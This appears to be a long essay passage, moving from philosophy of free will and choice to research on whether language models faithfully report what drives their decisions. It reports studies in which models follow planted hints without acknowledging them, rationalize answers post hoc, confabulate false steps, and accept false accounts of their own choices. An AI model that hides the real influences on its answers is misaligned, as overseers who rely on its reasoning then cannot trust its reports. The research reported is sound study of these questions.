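The philosopher Christian List thinks that the woman's options are open in a stronger sense. He argues that free will has three conditions, which he also applies to AI. The first is intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, which means that the agent could take more than one course of action. The third is causal control, which means that the agent's mental states make the difference to what the agent does.

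Determinism seems to rule out the second condition. Philosophers who want to avoid this have often said that "she could have taken B" means only that she would have succeeded if she had tried. List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, thinks this test is too easy to pass, because someone so obsessed that she could never try to take B would still pass it. He wants it to be really possible for the woman to take B.

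He argues that physics and psychology describe the world in different amounts of detail. Suppose that on Tuesday evening the woman is undecided. Her brain and surroundings could be in either of two slightly different physical states, *p* or *q*, and she would be undecided in exactly the same way in both. The laws of physics allow only one future for each state. From *p* she signs for A, and from *q* she signs for B. If we describe her physically, as being in *p*, she can only sign for A, but if we describe her just as an undecided woman, she can sign for either flat.

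List states this more generally. A history, *h*, gives the state of the world at each time, and *h*ₜ is the part of it up to time *t*. Determinism says that for any two physically possible histories,

if *h*ₜ = *h*′ₜ, then *h* = *h*′

so histories that agree up to some time agree for ever. He then adds a mapping, σ, which turns each physical state into a description of the agent and her circumstances. Several physical states can lead to the same description, as *p* and *q* do. Two physical histories that were always different can therefore look identical up to Tuesday once σ has removed the detail, and diverge on Wednesday. The histories branch at the level of agents although they never branch at the level of physics.

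This argument needs a reason to favour the less detailed description. List's reason, which he and Dietrich also gave in arguing about preferences, is that we should accept what our best theories of a subject refer to. The best theories of human behaviour refer to agents who have options, and in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* he argues that we can't explain what people do without free will. His approach also avoids a problem that *No Easy Compatibilism* identifies in more familiar approaches, which have to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are. Many philosophers won't accept either denial.

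However, leaving out detail makes alternatives appear in many places. "A coin is spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, and no one thinks the coin has a choice. List can answer that a coin isn't an intentional agent, but then the other conditions mostly determine what counts as choosing. Critics have also questioned whether physical facts can be left out of the description of an agent. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he says List must accept, and concludes that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agents.

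The two flats raise a problem that doesn't depend on physics. On Tuesday the woman is undecided, but by Wednesday she has her scores and weights and is ready to act on them. A full psychological description of her on Wednesday would include the scores, the weights and her readiness to act on them, and together they allow only A. List recognises that determinism in psychology would be a separate challenge. He also discusses Martin Luther, who stood by his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could do no other. In List's view, Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

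The woman could similarly have taken B only if she had cared less about quiet. If that counts as having had an alternative, her future doesn't have to branch at any level. It is enough that she considered B and would have taken it if it had come out ahead, as in the accounts of McCarthy and Drescher. So someone who rejects List's argument about free will can still accept that she chose.

### Does the comparison do any work?

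The exclusion argument, developed by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, challenges List's third condition. Every movement of the woman's hand as she signs has a complete physical cause in her nerves and muscles. If her preference for quiet is something other than these physical events, it seems to have nothing left to cause. It could be a second complete cause of the same movement, but it would be a strange coincidence if every action had two complete causes. According to the argument, the preference therefore does nothing.

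The claim that evaluations never cause anything is a bigger threat to choice than the claim about feeling, because it applies to comparing options as well as to the experience of comparing them. If it is true, nobody chooses, however carefully they compare their options.

List replies with a test for what makes the difference to an action. A state passes if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in other, similar circumstances. The woman's preference for quiet passes. If she had cared more about size, she would have taken B, and if she had cared about quiet on a different afternoon, with a few thousand neurons firing differently, she would still have taken A. The exact state of her neurons fails the first part of the test, because without it she would most likely have been in a slightly different state with the same preference, and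 signed for A anyway.

A supporter of the exclusion argument could accept all this and reply that it only shows which description is more useful, because the neurons still move the pen. That reply assumes that the preference and the neurons are competing causes, which they need not be. When a computer adds 5 and 7, its transistors produce every voltage, and it also displays 12 because it added 5 and 7. The adding is what the transistors are doing. If the woman's comparison is similarly something her neurons do, there is no second cause to exclude. If consisting of physical events were enough to exclude a cause, kidneys couldn't clean blood and storms couldn't sink ships.

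The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky makes a different case against free will in *Determined* (2023). He traces an act back from the brain activity a second earlier to the hormones of that morning, then to adolescence, childhood, genes and the culture of the person's ancestors, and finds nothing without earlier causes. He accepts that people form intentions and act on them, but says the important question is where those intentions came from. The woman may give quiet a weight of 0.7 because she grew up beside a railway. If so, she didn't choose the weight, but it still settled which flat she took.

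In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or praise. His best-known argument uses four cases in which a man called Plum weighs his reasons and then commits a murder. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, strict training in his community shaped him, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible in any of the others.

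Suppose, similarly, that neuroscientists secretly set the woman's weights to 0.7 and 0.3 this morning, and she then compares the flats and takes A. It seems wrong to give her much credit for her good sense. But she did represent both flats and take the one she ranked higher, so by the definition used here she made a choice. Pereboom thinks that people who believe in determinism can deliberate rationally, provided that they don't yet know what they will do and think their deliberation will affect it. His scepticism and Sapolsky's don't support the elimination claim, because they are about whether anyone deserves credit for a choice, and that question arises only if there was a choice.

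### Agency in living things

Helen Steward rejects both the sceptics' conclusion and the idea that a deterministic machine could choose. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an animal that acts settles something, such as whether its leg moves now. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled this before the animal was born, the animal would have nothing to settle, and so there would be no agents. She thinks it is far more certain that animals act than that determinism is true, so she rejects determinism. On her view, Drescher's virtual agent settles nothing, because the program settled everything at the start.

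How convincing Steward's argument is depends on what "settle" means. An addition has only one possible answer, so its result is settled in advance, but a calculator's adding still settles what appears on the screen. Steward's argument relies on the first sense. The definition of choice requires only the second, because it concerns how the system came to take one option, whether or not anything earlier guaranteed that it would.

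The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell reaches a similar position through biology. In *Free Agents* (2023), he traces agency back to the earliest organisms, which had to act to stay alive. He argues that physics leaves the future partly open, and that organisms evolved ways to control which possible future comes about. His doctoral student Henry Potter takes a related view in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). He describes a process of deliberation in which an agent can physically take more than one action and has enough control to select which, so the outcome is neither fixed in advance nor a matter of luck.

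It matters where in the process the openness comes in. If the woman's scores and weights put flat A ahead by 6.8 to 4.8 and she might still have taken B, then taking B would look like a slip. Openness is less of a problem when the flats tie, as they would at 6 each if the weights were equal. It could also come in earlier. Dennett suggested in "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want" that chance might affect which considerations occur to a person, who then decides by weighing them. The woman might or might not happen to remember the railway, for example. In that case the future is open until she remembers it, and the comparison still settles which flat she takes.

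Mitchell's account works better as an account of agency than of choice. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on the whole it moves towards food. This is good for the bacterium, and on Mitchell's view it is a simple form of acting for a reason. But the bacterium compares the current concentration with that of a moment ago, and doesn't represent two directions it could take, so its decision doesn't count as a choice.

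Food matters to a bacterium because it will die without any, whereas Drescher's virtual agent values fruit because a programmer gave fruit a positive number. The evaluations can still count as the agent's own, because it uses its numbers to compare two futures. A thermostat doesn't use its setting that way, even though someone else chose that too. Where the numbers came from can't be decisive either, since the woman didn't set her own weights and may owe them to a railway.

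## Do language models report what drives their decisions?

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of writing how to continue a text. Researchers can inspect the calculation behind a model's answer, change part of it and run it again. They can therefore check some of the reasons the model gives more directly than they can check whether the quiet led the woman to choose flat A.

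### How a model comes to give a reason

A language model passes the text so far through many layers of calculation to get a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. If someone then asks why the model gave that answer, it produces the explanation in the same way. It learned from text full of people explaining their decisions, so it can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason matches the calculation behind the answer. Some results of that calculation remain available while it writes the explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation uses them.

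Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The model's answer continues from this text, so the text can influence the answer, unlike a reason given afterwards. It can also be misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found that the answer a small model already leans towards shapes the reasoning it writes. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how models given an answer tend to reason backwards from it.

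### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test what a chain of thought leaves out by planting something in the prompt that shifts the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed the models several solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had similarly favored the right-most stockings and explained their choice by praising the knit.

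In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models weren't just being brief.

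Young's own study, from March 2026, covers 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

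| What the hint told the model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to position A, changed too few answers to compare.)

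These rates depend heavily on the method. Young found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed in the meantime. With a different automatic classifier, the overall rate for the same cases was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

People usually read only a model's final answer, which mentions hints much less often than its chain of thought does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. In 55.4 per cent of cases, they appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. This is a little like the Tübingen experiment on choice blindness, in which some participants noticed that a picture had been swapped but said nothing and gave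 reasons for choosing it anyway. In both cases, the explanation alone would suggest that the hint or swap had gone unnoticed.

Newer models still follow hints without acknowledging them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models on difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They measured how often a model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, but 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI shows only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so some acknowledgments in the full reasoning may be missing from the summary.

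Some hints gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate the answer. The rate at which most models followed these hints without acknowledging them was barely above chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always acknowledged them.

### When leaving something out is misleading

An incomplete reason can still be true. If the woman chose A for its quiet and its low rent, "because it's quieter" leaves out the rent but correctly gives one of her reasons. Zaman and Srivastava make this objection to the hint experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A chain of thought has to compress a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it may omit the hint but still describe other things that affected the answer. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned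 hints much more often when they were given more computation to answer.

Their objection means we can't treat every unmentioned hint as a confabulation. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, without mentioning any correction. Anyone who followed the steps as written would get a different answer, so the text can't be a full account of how the model reached its own.

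*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026) examines questions that the same model answered in opposite ways under two conditions. For most of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the step-by-step reasoning was highly similar both times, and only the closing statement of what the answer relied on changed. If nearly the same reasoning precedes both "yes" and "no", it probably didn't determine the answer. The exception was GPT-4o, which cited specific facts in one condition and said in the other that it didn't have any.

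### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of a calculation with the calculation itself. They traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it answered short questions, including 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the total, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced the answer, 95.

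When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had added the numbers, but not in this way. It had presumably learned to add by practising on sums and to explain addition by reading explanations, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

In the same study, the model's written steps did match its calculation when it worked out an easy square root. When a user asked for a cosine that was too hard for the model and suggested that the final answer was 4, it worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate result that would fit. The written steps looked like ordinary working in both cases, so a reader couldn't have told from the text alone which ones to believe.

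### Supplying what was missing

One can test some reasons by changing the facts they mention, even without tracing the calculation. If the woman says she rejected flat B because it had no lift, her friend can ask whether she would take it if it had a lift. Rastogi (2026) tried this with small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Each model chose between candidates described in short profiles, then named the one it had ruled out and what was missing from that profile.

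In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, taken from another film's profile, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

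Rastogi ran about 380 comparisons like this with Llama, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, each with four candidates. In 25 of them, the choice moved to the edited candidate only when he supplied the missing fact, and in 7 only when he added the irrelevant sentence. That difference was statistically significant, but he found no significant difference with six candidates or with three other models.

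With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile of a candidate the model had rejected by name than when he added it to the profile of one it hadn't mentioned. The rejected candidate was probably the runner-up, so any change to that profile might have changed the choice. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reasons caused the original choices, since asking again produces a second decision.

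### Reporting preferences chosen at random

The studies described so far tested whether models mention a particular influence. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how accurately a model can report its preferences. It used much the same method as the study in which people made a hundred choices between homes, and Adam Morris worked on both.

Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, and Macbeth took whichever flat had the higher weighted total. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, the models could not guess his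 preferences from common sense.

After this training, the models made new choices on behalf of the characters, and the researchers used those choices to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. They couldn't see their previous choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from them.

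The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, and those answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models therefore weren't just guessing what people usually like. This control doesn't show that the original models were bad at reporting their own preferences, because it compares their answers with the trained models' weights.

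Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. With these new characters, though, a model might do well by using common sense both to choose and to describe its choices.

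### Does the report depend on the preference?

The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth might, as a side effect, train it to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate without being based on the internal process that produced its choices.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that ordinary training for accurate self-reports can produce reports that don't depend on the internal state they are supposed to describe. In its experiments, changing that state during training, so that a report was correct only if it reflected the change, fixed the problem.

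In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for a connection within the model between its choices and its reports. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 characters but never trained it to report the weights behind those choices. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended preferences well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the match between reports and choices rose to 0.83, while the match between choices and intended preferences rose only to 0.92. So the model learned to choose in line with a preference well before it could report it.

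To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate reporter and an inaccurate one trained on the same character. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. They suggest that the inaccurate reporters stored the preference too late in the sequence of layers for the parts that put things into words to use it.

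An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. The model's reports were poor after training that could change all 40 of its layers, but much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20. In July 2026 work on "verbalizable representations", Gurnee and colleagues also studied which internal states a model can put into words.

These results make it less likely that accurate reports are a side effect, but they describe groups of models and simple preferences. Some models that reported accurately showed little overlap between the parts used for choosing and the parts used for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues say that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", one that describes its preferences accurately through a process unconnected to how it chooses.

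### Do models know more than an observer?

Researchers now give models the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, which is to do better than an outside observer. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict their own responses to questions. Each model predicted its responses better than a different model trained on the same data about its behaviour. But a model could do this by working out its response and then describing it, without access to the reasons for it.

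Other apparent successes have failed the test. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks tokens. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that another model given the same sentence could identify the temperature equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

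### Concepts that researchers put there

In October 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic published experiments testing whether language models can introspect. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept such as bread, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. It did so before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

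*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's proposed standard for introspective reports. A report must be accurate, must change if the internal state changes, and must not be inferred from the model's visible text. It must also come from a representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a model with internal activity about bread may be likely to say "bread" even if it doesn't represent that activity.

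A model might also detect only that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic* that the detection doesn't depend on which concept researchers inject. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can report a state it is in, not that it can report why it made a decision.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain an action. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for writing it. Hearing "swan" at the right moment had a similar effect on people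 in the *I Spy* experiment. The model's answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state, which is part of what introspection requires, but tampering with that state can make the answer false.

### Where people and models differ

People and models both report most accurately when the question names the considerations and the decision depended on them. The people choosing homes had a table of attributes, and Plunkett's models had a list of five attributes. The trained models' correlations of about 0.75 come close to people's, but the human figures are averages across individuals with no training in reporting, while the models had learned from dozens of correct reports.

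People and language models both report their processes less accurately when there are no intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon expected this when people use practised skills, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Models seldom left a hint unmentioned when they had to calculate the answer from a rule, perhaps because they needed to write the calculation down.

The comparison is weaker for simple hints. A professor's opinion is a respectable reason for an answer, unlike the position of a pair of stockings, yet the models in Young's study acknowledged it only about half the time. A person who relied on the professor would probably remember doing so, but might prefer not to say it. Training may have rewarded the models for answers that look independently worked out, but these experiments don't test that.

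Models also differ widely in how accurately they explain their choices, even when their explanations sound similar. Qwen3-32B came to report its trained preferences accurately, while the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up giving reports that tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. An accurate report from one model is therefore little reason to trust the reports of another, or even those of the same model earlier in its training.

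## Do language models commit to a choice and keep to it?

When the woman's friend asks why she took flat A, he assumes she had settled on it before she signed. Tests of whether reports are accurate often rest on the same assumption, but it needs to be tested separately. Split-brain patient P.S. did choose the snow shovel but gave a false reason for it, while people who accept a swapped photograph as their own pick explain a choice they never made.

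A system has committed to an option if its internal state already depends on which option it has chosen, and that difference guides what it does next. Suppose the woman settles on A on Tuesday night, tells nobody, and signs on Wednesday. If she had settled on B, something in her brain on Tuesday night would have been different. Researchers can look for such a difference inside a language model, then test whether the model keeps to its choice when someone misdescribes that choice or argues against it.

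### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. They asked five small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone.

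Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The team recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate, at the final colon. Using 500 questions of each kind, they averaged the activations that came before a final "yes" and subtracted the average of those that came before a final "no":

*w* = average before "yes" − average before "no"

The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's internal activity. The more closely the activations for a new question point in that direction, the more likely the model should be to end with "yes". The team tested this on another 500 questions of each kind. They scored how well it ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions on the scale used in the slideshow experiment, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that it predicts 90 per cent of the answers correctly.)

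| Kind of question | Average score for predicting the answer | Range across the five models | Average change in accuracy when models reasoned in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | +1 point |
| Is this action acceptable? | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | 0 points |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.91 | 0.81–0.96 | +9 points |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | +10 points |

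The models' answers were almost perfectly predictable for the two kinds of question on which written reasoning hardly helped. They were least predictable for the logic questions, where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the models worked out much of those answers while writing.

Predicting a model's answer doesn't show that the model has committed to it. The score for predicting Gemma 2 9B's answers to the sports questions from its early activity was 0.96, but when Cox and colleagues replaced its reasoning with a row of dots, the model changed 52 per cent of the sports answers it had previously got right. The early activity may have reflected a leaning, or features of the question that would lead the reasoning towards one answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type, though, replacing the reasoning changed no more than a fifth of the answers, so most of those answers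 didn't depend on the reasoning.

A model can still change an answer it reached early. The models' answers to the questions about anachronisms had been almost perfectly predictable, but when the team replaced the reasoning with a subtly wrong version, the models switched to the wrong answer in 52 to 78 per cent of cases.

### Forcing a wrong answer

To test whether the direction *w* affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering. Adding *w* should push the model towards "yes" and subtracting it should push towards "no". For comparison, the team pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to *w*. A large enough push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning until it is guessing, which would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions.

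Steering along *w* changed more answers than the random pushes did in every model and for every kind of question. Sometimes the written reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model that had answered a sports question correctly wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and changed its answer to "yes". Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, by which they mean reasoning that contains a false statement supporting the answer.

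In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. In one question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and Gemma 2 2B had to judge whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest. Under steering, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible.

The reasoning behind the wrong answers often contained false statements and also failed to support the answer. GPT-5-mini judged a random sample of 200 cases and found both faults in 108, only false statements in 47, and only a lack of support for the answer in 40. It called the remaining five sound, presumably by mistake, since all the answers were wrong. When it judged the same cases again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

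In the limes example, steering may have acted directly on the final "yes" or "no", because the team kept steering until the model had finished its answer. The example therefore doesn't show that the answer bypassed the model's reasoning. To rule out a direct effect, the team would have to stop steering just before the answer. The false statement about Messi is better evidence that *w* carries more than a preference for one word, because steering also changed what the model wrote before its answer.

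The team also tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms. Steering hardly changed its answers, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the chain of thought. They tested only one such model, and a different way of steering might have worked better.

### A secret choice that nobody made

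Most of the questions in that study had a right answer. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov looked at what happens when nothing favours one option over another. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later he asked which option they had chosen.

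A person who follows this instruction might think of option 3 one time and option 7 another, and something in her brain would differ between the two. But with its settings fixed, the model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Every game had the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time, whatever number it gave later.

This doesn't rule out that the model had settled on the same option in every game. But its answers should then have clustered on that option, and they were spread across all ten.

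Shkolnikov then found that the models could keep a secret choice once the text contained one. He added a line such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When he later asked for the number of the chosen option, the models gave about 99.9 per cent of the probability to the right one. When he asked instead for the value listed beside that option, both models got it right in all 160 cases.

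In an earlier study, Yifan Luo and colleagues played a guessing game with language models and repeatedly asked them what they had secretly picked. The answers changed during the game, which Luo and colleagues interpreted as a change in what the model believed. Another explanation is that the model had no stored choice. Each new question changes the text and therefore the model's state, so such a model may well give a different number each time. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice was in the text, and almost none when there was one.

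These results apply to a model that has to choose without writing anything down. A model that wrote "I'll take 8" in a hidden chain of thought could retrieve that choice later, as long as the program kept the text available to it.

### Why the explanation follows the draw

A choice can also enter the text when the model names an option. In another version of the game, Shkolnikov had the program sample an option and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers followed that option about 99 per cent of the time. When he asked the model why it had made that choice, its explanations followed the sampled option too.

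Suppose a model gives option 3 a probability of 12 per cent and option 7 a probability of 11 per cent. The program draws a random number, which selects option 3. If someone then asks why the model chose 3, the model will most likely give a reason for choosing 3, because "3" is already in the text. If the draw had selected 7, the same model would have given a reason for choosing 7. The reason it gives might correctly explain why 3 had a fairly high probability, but it can't explain why the model named 3 rather than 7 on this occasion, because nothing in the model before the draw determined that.

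In another version, Shkolnikov told the model which option it had chosen and why: the option was even-numbered. When asked to explain the choice, the model gave that reason. The models can therefore repeat a reason given in the text, and they produce one when none is given. People do much the same when the photograph they picked is swapped for another and they are asked to explain their choice, although they, unlike the models, did choose one of the two faces.

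Sampling can also produce an answer to which the model gave a lower probability. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling rules usually excluded the false answer. They left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. False answers were sampled even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. If models behave here as they did in the guessing game, a model might then defend the answer it had given a lower probability.

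### People who judge answers for a living

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developers train the model to produce answers like those the annotators prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice if someone swapped their choices, as Johansson and Hall had done with photographs of faces.

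Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers. For half of the pairs, they then saw a page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and explained why they had picked it. Four of each person's pages showed the answer they had rejected. People missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The other answer claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun. When the rejected answer appeared as the participant's choice, they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

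Most of the explanations were not like this. Wu used language models, with a manual check, to identify which of the two answers each explanation described:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the screen | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to match either | 35.5% |

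People who missed a swap were more likely to give reasons that fitted their real choice than the false one. They seem to have partly remembered why they chose as they did, even while accepting the wrong answer as theirs. The original experiments with faces could not show this as clearly, because "she has a nice smile" may be true of both women, whereas a remark about Columbus's plans can be traced to one text. This is some evidence that people's ordinary explanations draw on what they were thinking when they chose.

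Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, as in the Tübingen experiments. Nine people who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though they may have worked it out only then.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave similar pairs of answers to fifteen language models. Each model picked one and explained why. If the model had picked B, for example, the experimenter replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to say more about what made A stronger.

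Nine of the models accepted this false account in at most 1.5 per cent of the 200 trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the experimenter in 99 of 100 trials. In the remaining trial, it first preferred B because B tried to steer the conversation towards a solution. After the false account, it preferred A and called B "an unnecessary and confusing tangent".

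The models did much better than the annotators, but they had a much easier task. The models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation, while the annotators could no longer see the answers they had picked and had to rely on memory.

Wu repeated the test to see how far the models relied on their written reasons, this time letting them write only a label, such as "B", when they first chose. Acceptance of false accounts rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time, and one accepted fewer false accounts. The study's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not most of the models.

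A bare "B" fully records which answer the model chose, so the four models had the information they needed. They may have relied on finding a clash between the reasons they had written and the experimenter's claim. Wu suggests that the six consistently accurate models instead went back to the two original answers. That would mean judging them again, so a model could object to the false account simply because it still preferred B, without registering that it had chosen B the first time. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

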